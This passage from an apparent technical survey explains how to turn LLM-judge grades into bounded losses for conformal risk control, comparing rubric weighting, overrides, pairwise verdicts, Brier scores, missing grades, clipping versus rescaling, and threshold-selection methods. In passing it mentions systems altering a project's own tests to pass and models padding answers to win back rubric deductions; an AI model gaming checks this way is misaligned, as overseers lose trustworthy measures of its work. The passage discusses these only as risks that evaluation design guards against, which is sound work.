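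Risk control's theorems hold for any bounded loss, however its values are spaced, so the objection to equal steps is about what the loss means. The Rasch model doesn't fully resolve this objection, because its thresholds measure how much better an answer must be to earn another point, while a loss should measure how much harm a worse answer does.

A more direct solution is to state what each grade costs. Suppose a shop's help desk grades answers from 1 to 5 and estimates that a 5 costs nothing, a 4 costs $1 in extra reading time, a 3 costs $5 because the customer writes again, a 2 costs $20 and a 1 costs $50. Dividing by the maximum of $50 gives losses of 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 and 1. A target of 0.10 means an average cost of at most $5 per question, which a manager can compare with the cost of having people answer.

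The spacing between the losses assigned to the grades can decide which of two systems looks better. A system that always scores 3 and one that scores 5 half the time and 1 the other half both have a risk of 0.5 under linear spacing. With the help desk's loss values, their risks are 0.10 and 0.50. If a 3 had nearly the same loss as a 1, the second system would have the lower risk. The spacing doesn't affect the order if, for every grade, one system has at least as large a share of answers at or above that grade as the other.

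The estimates will be rough, and people may disagree about them. But a linear loss would also have assigned costs, of $0, $12.50, $25, $37.50 and $50, and nobody at the help desk believes those figures.

### Pass-fail losses and partial credit

A pass-fail loss is easy to interpret because its risk is the share of answers that fail. With a linear loss, a risk of 0.10 could come from many small flaws or from a few complete failures.

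Judges may also agree with people more often on simple verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had three judges check long research reports against expert criteria. Agreement with human graders, measured by macro F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts), was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not, and 0.53 to 0.57 when the judges could also award partial credit. Part of this gap is expected, because a judge guessing at random would score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. Some of it probably remains after allowing for that, but this doesn't show that coarser scales are always better. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use their memories of a user, compared several rubric sizes and found that three judge models agreed with one another most often on a five-point rubric. It still used three points for one task, whose natural outcomes were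 failure, partial success and success.

Partial credit preserves information that a strict pass mark discards. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 expert-written programming tasks. For four of the models, only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs earned full credit, so a pass-fail loss would put them all between 0.96 and 0.99. With partial credit, these four scored from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

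Graded losses also tend to vary less than pass-fail losses. A loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so if its mean is μ, the mean of its square is at most μ. Its variance is therefore at most μ − μ², and a pass-fail loss always has exactly this variance. In the five-score example, the linear loss has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.292 − 0.40² = 0.132, while a pass-fail loss with the same mean would have a variance of 0.24. Some risk-control bounds use the variance and leave a smaller margin when it is low.

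*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) measured both kinds of loss, using 1 − F1 for extracting names or data fields and 1 − exact match for short answers. On Few-NERD, a collection of text with labeled names, the graded loss had a mean of 0.540 and a variance of 0.164, compared with a variance of 0.248 for a pass-fail loss with the same mean. For data fields, the two variances were 0.007 and 0.032. But on WNUT-17, another collection of labeled names, the graded loss varied nearly as much as a pass-fail one (0.237 compared with 0.250), probably because most texts there contain so few names that F1 is usually 0 or 1.

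The lower variance of graded losses assumes that the graded and pass-fail losses have equal means. If 1% of answers are disastrous, a pass-fail loss that counts only those answers as failures has a variance of about 0.01, which is lower than the variance of most graded losses.

### Weighted criteria and severe errors

When a judge checks a list of criteria, each gets a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ. If the weights add up to 1, the loss

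ℓ = 1 − Σ wᵢcᵢ

is also between 0 and 1.

If a criterion doesn't apply to a question, counting it as met prevents the loss on that question from reaching 1, and counting it as failed prevents the loss from reaching 0. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, drops such a criterion and shares its weight among the others in the same category. If three criteria in a category have weights of 6%, 4% and 2% and the last doesn't apply, the other two rise to 7.2% and 4.8%.

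With many criteria, even the most important may carry little weight. The heaviest criterion in *MBABench-2.0*, the accuracy of the final calculation, counts for 10.36% of the score when all the criteria apply. A spreadsheet that failed only this criterion would have a loss of just 0.10. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a test for this problem. Experts first identify the essential criteria, and the test finds the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing just one of them. With Pang and colleagues' weights, an answer that fails only on faithfulness, by inventing a fact, keeps 80% of the score and has a loss of 0.20.

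Vrdoljak and colleagues handle severe errors with two extra rules. A run that lacks an essential property has its score capped at, for example, 0.60, so its loss is at least 0.40 however well it does on the other criteria. A run that violates a basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, scores 0 and has a loss of 1. If κ is the cap, the loss is

- 1, if the run violates a basic condition;
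- otherwise max(1 − Σ wᵢcᵢ, 1 − κ), if it lacks an essential property;
- otherwise 1 − Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Such a rule would catch the reply about the seasons that earns every checklist point but then recommends looking at the winter sun.

*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives a score of 0 to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion, on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written up. An answer that passes every mandatory criterion scores at least 0.40, so the loss is either 1 or at most 0.60.

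Overrides make a guarantee more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a question has five mandatory criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 3% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, about 14% of answers that meet all five criteria will get a loss of 1. Wrongly passing a single criterion can also give a lower loss to an answer that should get a 1. It therefore makes sense to use few overrides and to word them so that a judge can check them easily. Where possible, a program should check them instead, as it can for altered test files.

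A deduction is weaker than an override because a system can earn the points back. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models trained on rubric scores and notes that adding content can offset a deduction. Each part of its rubric ends with a clause that cancels all credit for that part if the answer fails in a specified way, such as by delaying urgent care. The other parts still count, so a long answer can make up the lost credit there. A developer who tunes a system to lower its judged loss would face the same problem.

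Some rubrics allow scores below zero. On some of its dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives each criterion a factor of 1 if met, 0.5 if partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. It then sets any negative total to 0. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 100/7 × 2.5 = 35.7 and a loss of 0.64. Under this rule, an answer that omits everything and one that gets everything wrong both have a loss of 1. Setting *a* in the linear formula to −50, the lowest possible total, would give them losses of 0.67 and 1.

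HealthBench has the same issue, since its criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method divides the points earned by the total positive points, averages over conversations, and only then clips the average to lie between 0 and 1. That works for a leaderboard, but risk control needs a bounded loss for every answer, and an answer that scores −0.8 would have a loss of 1.8. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score, which bounds the loss but raises the negative scores of harmful answers to 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.8 average 0.2 under the first method and 0.47 under the second. A developer could instead set a to −1 for all questions and clip anything lower. The losses would then be 0.05, 0.25 and 0.90, so the harmful answer would still have a higher loss than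 a useless one, which would score 0 and have a loss of 0.5.

### Wins, ties and losses

A pairwise verdict compares a system's answer with one from a fixed baseline. The usual conversion assigns a loss of 0 if the system wins, 0.5 if it ties and 1 if it loses. A system as good as its baseline has a risk of 0.5, so it must beat the baseline almost every time to meet a target of 0.10. This loss also doesn't measure absolute quality, because an answer can win by being less wrong than the baseline's. If the developer changes the baseline, the old threshold no longer applies.

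The value for a tie depends on the aim. Suppose a system wins 50 comparisons against a baseline, ties 30 and loses 20. The usual conversion counts a tie as 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.35. A developer who only wants the system to be no worse than the baseline can count ties as 0, which gives 0.20, and one who wants an improvement can count them as 1, which gives 0.50.

*Before the Action* (2026) uses a judge with five possible verdicts, which distinguish "better" from "significantly better" and are converted to losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A program averages the verdicts from both orders of the answers, so a win in one order and an equal loss in the other average to 0.5, the same as a tie. *Before the Action* also records whether the two verdicts agree in direction, to distinguish these cases. Subtracting one system's pointwise loss from another's would preserve the size of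 the difference, but the result can be negative.

### The squared error of a stated probability

Some judges return a probability, p, that an answer is correct. If y is 1 when the answer really is correct and 0 when it isn't, the Brier loss is

ℓ = (p − y)².

The Brier loss measures the judge's error. If a judge gives a wrong answer a 0.8 probability of being correct, its loss is 0.64. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.02, its loss is almost 0, even though the answer is bad. A low Brier risk therefore shows that the judge is reliable, but not whether the system it grades is. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the Brier loss this way for judges of safety and proves upper bounds on its average.

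ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose the Brier score to measure models' confidence in their own answers because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honesty gives the lowest expected loss. If the true chance that an answer is correct is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest 0.7 gives 0.21 and a claim of certainty gives 0.30. The plain distance between p and y doesn't have this property. With the same q, it gives 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for certainty, so it would reward overconfidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the Brier score is also proper when a model spreads its probability over several possible statements of confidence.

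The term q(1 − q) remains even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. If a judge can't be more than 70% certain, its Brier risk can't fall below 0.21, however strict the threshold on its calibration.

Applying the linear conversion to the probability p that an answer is correct gives a loss of 1 − p, which needs no human label. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the average of 1 − p is the expected share of wrong answers, but they are often inaccurate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a judge's stated probabilities that answer A was better than answer B for 490 pairs. Probabilities between 0.8 and 1 averaged 0.88, but A won only 76% of those comparisons. The average loss for choosing A would therefore have been 0.12 based on the judge's probabilities and 0.24 based on the actual results. Probabilities taken from the model's tokens were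 less accurate, with an average error of 0.27 across the probability ranges, compared with 0.12 for stated probabilities.

### Answers without a usable grade

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that judges sometimes gave scores outside the allowed limits, had their replies cut off, wrote "well done" instead of a number, or gave a range such as 7–8. Praise without a number and cut-off replies together made up over half of the failures for every judge it tested.

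Dropping such answers from the calibration set biases the risk unless they resemble the graded ones, and the size of the bias is easy to work out. Let m be the share of answers without a grade, R_g the average loss of the graded answers, and R_m the average loss that the others would have had. The true average is

(1 − m)R_g + mR_m.

Dropping the ungraded answers gives R_g, which is too low by m(R_m − R_g). Ungraded answers are probably worse than the rest, because a rambling or broken answer makes a longer prompt and is harder to grade.

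*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* contains some evidence of this. One of its judges, Gemma-4-31B-it, failed to return a completeness score for 50 of 1,200 answers, or 4%. Among the 35 answers that had hit the length limit, most of which had broken down into repeated or invented text, it failed on 5, or 14%. These counts are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. The researchers analyzed only answers that all five judges had scored, and they acknowledge that their results describe only those answers. A guarantee from a calibration set filtered this way would also apply only to such answers, but the system's users would also receive answers that a judge can't grade.

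The safe rule is to give every missing grade a loss of 1. The average loss is then never too low, and it is too high by at most m. The same judge returned no correctness score for 4.75% of the answers. Under this rule, that would raise an average loss of 0.07 on the graded answers to 0.114 overall, above a target of 0.10. According to its documentation, context-bench follows this rule by giving the lowest score when a call to the judge fails.

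Other rules suit other purposes. *LaoBench* (2025), which compares models in the Lao language, asks the judge once more and then records a tie. A tie is neutral between two equal systems, but it raises the score of a system that loses most of its comparisons. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated each refusal on their four-option questions as a random answer with 25% confidence. They point out that excluding refusals would have favored the models that refuse the hardest questions.

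Recovering missing grades is better than penalizing them. Asking the judge again may not work, because at a temperature of 0 the judges in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* failed on the same answers every time. A higher token limit or a different prompt is more likely to work. A second model can look for a grade that the program missed. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* did this for models' answers about medical images, and the share of usable answers on tumor measurements rose from 77.0% to 89.7%. If the judge gives a range such as 7–8, the program can use the worse end.

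Failure rates also differ between judges. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 9.7% of outputs got no label because the judging models failed, and smaller models failed more often. Switching to a smaller judge can therefore raise the measured risk even if the system's answers haven't changed. The rule for missing grades should be the same in calibration and in use. If only a few dozen grades are missing, people can supply them.

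## Losses that compare two systems and can be negative

A help desk that pays for a large model may want to send some questions to a cheaper one, provided that the answers get hardly any worse. The loss that fits this aim is the difference between two ordinary losses on the same question:

ℓ = ℓ_new − ℓ_base

If a judge gives the small model's answer 7 out of 10 and the large model's answer 9, their losses are 0.3 and 0.1, so ℓ = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the small model's answer scores higher, ℓ is negative. Because each loss is between 0 and 1, ℓ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but many risk-control procedures don't allow negative losses.

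### Reasons to measure against a baseline

An absolute target may be impossible to meet. If the large model has a risk of 0.22, sending some questions to a weaker model is unlikely to lower the risk to 0.10. At least one setting always meets a relative target, because sending every question to the large model makes ℓ zero each time. The developer can then look for the cheapest setting whose average ℓ provably stays below α.

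Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied this idea to early exit. An early-exit language model can pick its next token from an intermediate layer, instead of the last, if its confidence there reaches a threshold λ. A lower λ saves more computation. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) chooses similarly between a model that reasons at length and one that uses less computation by answering directly. The baseline can also be the same model with less information. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, compare the answer a model gives after reading material from a user with the answer it gives without that material.

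A relative guarantee does not limit the baseline's own errors. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) splits the loss into the baseline's error and the error that the more efficient system adds. With a baseline risk of 0.22 and α = 0.05, the more efficient system's risk could be as high as 0.27.

Taking the difference between two systems' scores removes some of a judge's errors. If the judge marks every answer one point too low, ℓ stays the same unless a score reaches the end of the scale, but a preference for one system's style still affects ℓ.

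Schuster and colleagues also describe how to avoid negative losses by measuring how much the new output differs from the baseline's. This needs no reference answer, but it counts every change as harm, including improvements. For one news article, the faster of two early-exit settings produced a summary that differed more from the full model's text but was closer to the reference.

### Clipping and rescaling

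Clipping, which Schuster and colleagues introduced for early exit, is the simpler way to bring ℓ into the range from 0 to 1. They replace ℓ with max(0, ℓ), so every improvement counts as 0. The clipped loss is never smaller than ℓ, so a guarantee on its average also covers the average of ℓ. But even if a system often beats the baseline, those improvements don't offset the cases where it does worse.

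Wynn and colleagues keep the improvements by rescaling. If ℓ always lies between a and b, they use

ℓ' = (ℓ − a)/(b − a) and α' = (α − a)/(b − a).

With a = −1 and b = 1, an answer as good as the baseline's gets a loss of 0.5, and a target of 0.05 becomes 0.525.

Let R be the average of ℓ over all future inputs and R' the average of ℓ'. Averaging preserves a linear formula, so R' = (R − a)/(b − a). The target α' is rescaled in the same way, and b − a is positive, so R' ≤ α' exactly when R ≤ α. Controlling either risk therefore controls the other, with the same probability 1 − δ. If the target were left at 0.05 after the loss was rescaled, R would have to be at most −0.90.

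### Which repair is less strict

Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and tests one threshold. Hoeffding's margin for a loss between 0 and 1 is 0.034. With clipping, the average clipped loss in the sample must be at most 0.05 − 0.034 = 0.016. With rescaling, the average of ℓ' must be at most 0.525 − 0.034 = 0.491. On the original scale, the margin doubles to 0.068, so the average of ℓ must be at most 0.05 − 0.068 = −0.018. This means the new system must do better than the baseline in the sample for the developer to show that it isn't more than 0.05 worse.

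Let h be the average harm, counting improvements as 0, and let g be the average gain, counting harm as 0. Clipping requires h ≤ 0.016, and rescaling requires h − g ≤ −0.018. Rescaling therefore allows more harm than clipping whenever g is above 0.034, a threshold equal to one Hoeffding margin.

Real systems fall on both sides of this line. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. They collected 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without, and graded them with GPT-5.4 mini. They report the average change in accuracy and the average size of the change per question, which give approximate values for h and g. The last two columns apply the limits above, as if each row came from 1,000 calibration questions.

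| Model and benchmark | Average ℓ | Harm h | Gain g | Clipping | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro | −0.003 | 0.011 | 0.014 | Passes | Fails |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA-Diamond | −0.085 | 0.026 | 0.111 | Fails | Passes |
| Mistral Large 3 on GPQA-Diamond | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.042 | Fails | Fails |

A developer who clips losses based on one answer from each system would see more apparent harm than these figures show, because Zhang and colleagues averaged many answers per question and subtracted an estimate of the remaining noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the developer compares the model with itself. The second answer is worse than the first a quarter of the time and better a quarter of the time, so the average of ℓ is 0 but the average clipped loss is 0.25.

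Noise in the judge's scores has the same effect. If two systems return equally good answers and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point out of ten, the average clipped loss is about 0.056, which already exceeds the target. Averaging several scores before clipping reduces the problem. When the two answers are identical, the program should grade the text once and use that score for both.

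More calibration data helps rescaling more than clipping, because rescaling's margin is twice as large. A new system that matches its baseline on every example needs 461 calibration examples to pass with clipping and 1,843 with rescaling. With unlimited data, both margins vanish, and rescaling accepts every system that clipping accepts, plus those whose gains offset their harm.

A compromise is to clip only the large gains. If the developer treats any ℓ below −0.2 as −0.2, the range has length 1.2 and the margin is 0.041. This could suit judges' scores when improvements of one or two points are common and larger ones are rare. The developer must choose the cut-off before looking at the calibration data.

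### Bounds that change the comparison

Schuster and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues both use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula as part of a procedure for testing candidate thresholds. The bound is tightest when the average loss is near 0 or 1, which favors clipping, because rescaling moves the average close to 0.5. In the example with 1,000 calibration examples, switching from Hoeffding's bound raises the limit on the clipped average from 0.016 to 0.037, but raises the limit on the average of ℓ only from −0.018 to −0.008. Rescaling is now less strict than clipping only if the average gain is above 0.045.

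Neither bound accounts for how much the losses vary. If most answers are as good as the baseline's, nearly all the rescaled losses are exactly 0.5, but both bounds allow for half of them being 0 and half being 1. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, 40 go from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right and 920 don't change. The clipped average is 0.04 and the average of ℓ is 0, so both repairs fail under both bounds. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance and gives a margin of about 0.036 for ℓ, so the unclipped loss passes. The clipped loss still fails, because its margin of 0.022 brings the total to 0.062.

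*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) extends another variance-sensitive bound to losses between −B and B, which makes clipping unnecessary. Jazbec and colleagues repeated Schuster and colleagues' experiments on summaries and question answering with 100 and 1,000 calibration examples, instead of the original's roughly 8,000. Their method saved more computation than the original under the same guarantee. The method requires the average loss not to increase as λ increases. They note that clipping can sometimes restore this property when the unclipped loss lacks it.

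Conformal risk control also allows negative losses, because it only requires the loss to have a maximum. With 1,000 examples and a maximum of 1, the average of ℓ can be as high as 0.049. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The original theorem also requires that raising λ never increases the loss on any single example, which early exit often violates. Jazbec and colleagues argue that it is enough for the average loss to fall as λ rises, but one step of their proof treats the chosen threshold as independent of the new example, which it isn't. Their high-probability result doesn't depend on that step.

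### An experiment with misleading context

Wynn and colleagues wanted a model to benefit from good material in the prompt while limiting the harm from bad material. Earlier research had found that wrong examples in a prompt harm a model's answers mostly in its later layers. Their system therefore answers from the first layer whose confidence reaches λ. If no layer reaches it, the system gives the full model's answer to the question alone, known as the zero-shot answer. The relative loss compares the system's answer with the zero-shot answer and is negative when the material helps.

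They tested four Llama models on eight classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and detecting hate speech. Each prompt contained labeled examples, and in half of the prompts the labels were wrong. The models had apparently memorized some of the datasets, so the researchers replaced the real labels with unrelated words such as "river" and "stone". They also allowed exits only from the second half of the layers, because earlier layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The average loss did not fall steadily as λ rose, so they chose thresholds with Learn then Test, which doesn't require a steady decrease.

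Clipping and rescaling both kept the measured risk below the target, but rescaling allowed much earlier exits. At a target of 0.05, the system ran 53% fewer layers with rescaling than with clipping, averaged over the models and tasks. Half of the prompts contained correct examples, so the gains that clipping discards were large. On tasks where the new system seldom beats the baseline, rescaling would probably have a smaller advantage or even do worse than clipping.

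The ninth task used the T5-Large model on SQuAD v2.0, a set of questions about short passages. Some passages contain the answer, and others are misleading and contain only a plausible wrong one. The saving reached 81.8% of layers. The system fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. When it did so on a misleading passage, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time. But the fallback missed most of the cases where it would have helped, because at λ = 0.5 the zero-shot answer was better for about 20% of the questions with misleading passages.

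These results don't test a judge. The eight classification tasks have fixed labels. GPT-5 wrote up to five reference answers for each SQuAD question that had no accepted answers, but Wynn and colleagues don't say that it graded anything or name the measure that compared answers with references. The references are still a weak point because the measured harm from misleading passages depends on them. If GPT-5 invented an answer to a question that has none, a correct refusal would count as an error.

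### Harm that the average hides

The guarantee covers the average over helpful and misleading inputs together, so the average on misleading inputs alone can exceed the target. Suppose half of the inputs are misleading and have an average ℓ of 0.15, while the other half have an average of −0.10. The overall average is 0.025, below a target of 0.05, although the misleading half averages three times the target. If the share of misleading inputs later rises to 80%, the overall average becomes 0.10, which is above the target. Wynn and colleagues found that their method worked for mixtures with between 5% and 90% misleading examples, but they calibrated and tested on the same mixture each time.

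Clipping offers some protection here because gains can't offset harm. If a share w of inputs is misleading and the average clipped loss is at most α, the average loss on misleading inputs is at most α/w. For α = 0.05, the bound is 0.10 when half of the inputs are misleading and 0.50 when a tenth are. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the risk on misleading prompts sometimes exceeded the target even with clipping. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that choose between thinking and non-thinking models.

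The harm can be concentrated in a few questions. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the meaningless text lowered Mistral Large 3's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by only 3 points on average, but by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. They found almost no correlation between models in the question-by-question changes on all four of their benchmarks, so testing one model wouldn't reveal which questions are risky for another.

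When a developer can identify groups in advance, for example by language or subject, calibrating each group separately gives each its own guarantee but requires more data. Splitting 1,000 examples into two equal groups raises Hoeffding's margin for clipped losses to 0.048 in each, so a group could pass a target of 0.05 only if its average clipped loss were at most 0.002.

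## How risk control uses a bounded loss

A developer who has a bounded loss and a calibration set must still choose the threshold λ. Three common methods for this are conformal risk control, risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test. Each is used to find the least strict threshold that the calibration losses can justify, but the methods differ in what they guarantee and in how much margin they leave below the target.

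The examples below again use a gate in which a withheld answer has a loss of 0. Unless stated otherwise, they use n = 200 calibration answers, a target α of 0.10 and a δ of 0.1.

### Conformal risk control

Let R̂(λ) be the average calibration loss at threshold λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

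If no λ qualifies, the system uses its strictest setting. With n = 200 and B = 1, the rule requires R̂(λ) to be at most (201 × 0.10 − 1)/200 = 0.0955. The 200 losses can total at most 19.1, compared with 20 without the margin.

The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who can also see the next example's loss at every threshold. This developer chooses λ′, the smallest λ at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the examples, and exchangeability makes the unseen example equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α. The real rule counts the unseen loss as B, the worst case, so its threshold is at least as strict as λ′. If a stricter threshold never increases a loss, the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

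The last step requires that raising λ never increase the loss on any example. The gate meets this condition because raising λ either leaves the loss unchanged or reduces it to 0. But if the developer assigns a loss of 0.2 to declining to answer, raising λ can increase the loss on a perfect answer from 0 to 0.2. The strictest setting then has a loss of 0.2 on every question. If α is below 0.2, this breaks another assumption of the theorem, that the loss at the strictest setting is never above α.

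The theorem also requires losses that are right-continuous in the threshold λ. A gate that releases answers scoring exactly λ violates this condition. The formula could then give a threshold equal to a bad answer's score, and the gate would release that answer. Releasing only answers that score above λ, or searching a fixed list of thresholds, avoids the problem.

Unless the loss moves in only one direction as the setting changes, the rule can fail badly, because it may choose a setting that passed by luck. Suppose a developer uses the same formula to choose among 100 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 0.15. A prompt passes if it fails on 19 or fewer of the 200 calibration questions, and each has about a 1.5% chance of doing so. If the prompts' results are independent, there is a nearly 80% chance that at least one passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses whose expected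 value comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

They also repair losses that rise with λ by replacing each loss with the largest loss that the same example has at λ or any stricter setting. The new losses can't rise with λ, so the theorem applies, but the system may become far too cautious if the original losses often rose. Newer work weakens the requirement that losses never rise with λ. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. It shows that losses meeting this requirement make the chosen setting stable when one example is added, and that this stability is enough to control the risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves guarantees for a finite list of settings when the calibration set is large relative to the list.

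### What an average guarantee allows

The expected loss in this theorem is an average over both calibration sets and future questions. A developer normally has only one calibration set, and *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that the guarantee may not hold for a particular set.

With a pass-fail loss, the rule allows 19 failures among the 200 answers. If no confidence scores are tied and the system makes enough mistakes to need a gate, the true risk of the threshold the rule picks follows a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 181. The mean is 0.0995, just below the target of 0.10, but a developer who calibrates once has a 47% chance of a true risk above 0.10 and about an 8% chance of one above 0.13.

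With more calibration data, the risk varies less from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeatedly split their data at random into calibration and test sets. In a tumor-detection task with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.10, the measured risk averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. In an image-labeling task with 4,000 calibration images, the average was 0.0996 and the standard deviation was 0.0052. Some of this variation comes from measuring the risk on a limited test set, so the true risks varied less.

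If the losses are independent, nonnegative and don't jump at the same thresholds, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or about 0.090 here, so it isn't far below the limit α.

An average guarantee may suit a company that recalibrates hundreds of systems and cares about their combined losses. For a single medical system, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that it may be more useful to keep the risk below the target with high probability over the calibration data, which is the guarantee with a δ. Neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. The guarantee with a δ limits how often calibration produces a bad threshold, but not how bad that threshold can be. If the risk is at most 0.10 for 90% of calibration sets and could be 1 for the rest, the expected loss could be as high as 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

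### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates and colleagues designed their method for systems that return a set of possible answers, where a larger λ gives a larger set and a smaller loss. In a gate, a stricter threshold reduces the loss, as a larger set does in their method.

The method needs an upper confidence bound for the risk at each λ, a number that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The developer starts from the strictest setting and lowers λ only as long as the bound stays below α. With 200 examples, Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 10/400) = 0.076, so the average calibration loss must be below about 0.024. The losses can add up to only 4.8, a quarter of what conformal risk control allows.

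The developer can check hundreds of thresholds without increasing the chance of being misled, because only one of them matters. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. If the risk falls as λ rises, every threshold with a risk above α is below λ*. The developer can only reach one of those by passing λ* on the way down, which requires the bound at λ* to be below the true risk. That happens with probability at most δ.

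This argument requires only that the overall risk move in one direction, so individual losses can sometimes rise. It also requires independent examples from the same source as the future questions, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

### Learn then Test

Some systems have settings with no natural order, such as a list of prompts, or have two thresholds at once. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues handle these by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test:

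1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take as the hypothesis that its risk is above α, and compute a p-value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of u or lower is at most u.
3. Accept settings whose p-values are low enough, using a rule that keeps the chance of accepting even one bad setting at or below δ.
4. Use any accepted setting.

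The simplest rule for the third step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidate settings. Fixed-sequence testing is often better. The developer fixes an order in advance, tests each setting in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

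Suppose a gate has four possible thresholds and a pass-fail loss.

| Threshold λ | Failures in 200 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.00001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.0014 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 0.21 |

Fixed-sequence testing from the top accepts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and stops at 0.6. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.025 or less, so it accepts only 0.9 and 0.8. With 100 candidates it would require 0.001, and no setting with more than 7 failures could pass. But with a fixed order, one unlucky result near the start prevents the developer from reaching better settings further down.

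This argument holds even if the loss both rises and falls as the setting changes. Because the guarantee covers every accepted setting at once, the developer can reuse the calibration data to choose among them, for example by picking the one that answers the most questions. If a system has to meet several targets, say 0.10 for wrong answers and 0.01 for dangerous ones, each setting's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the separate targets.

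*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses Learn then Test to find prompts whose average loss is acceptable. The loss can come from a language model that scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness, as long as the loss is bounded. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set its single hallucination threshold but Learn then Test for omissions, where it has to set two parameters together.

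Learn then Test also suits guarantees about only the answers that users receive, where the average loss can rise as the gate gets stricter. If a gate releases 100 answers with 10 failures, and a stricter one releases 10 of them with 2 failures, the failure rate rises from 10% to 20%. The test for each threshold uses only the answers released at that threshold, so the margin grows as fewer answers are released. With 80 released answers, Hoeffding's margin is 0.12, so even a threshold with no failures couldn't meet a target of 0.10 under that bound.

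| Method | What stays at or below α | Calibration data | Must the loss move one way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable with future examples | Yes, on every example |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Risk of the chosen setting, with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent, from the same source | The overall risk must |
| Learn then Test | Risk of every accepted setting, with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent, from the same source | No |

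### Bounds and the variance of the loss

Hoeffding's simple margin allows for half the losses to be 0 and half to be 1, which can't happen when a system's risk is near 0.10.

A tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality takes this into account. If the true risk is α, the chance of a calibration average of R̂ or lower, for R̂ below α, is at most

exp(−n · h(R̂, α)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

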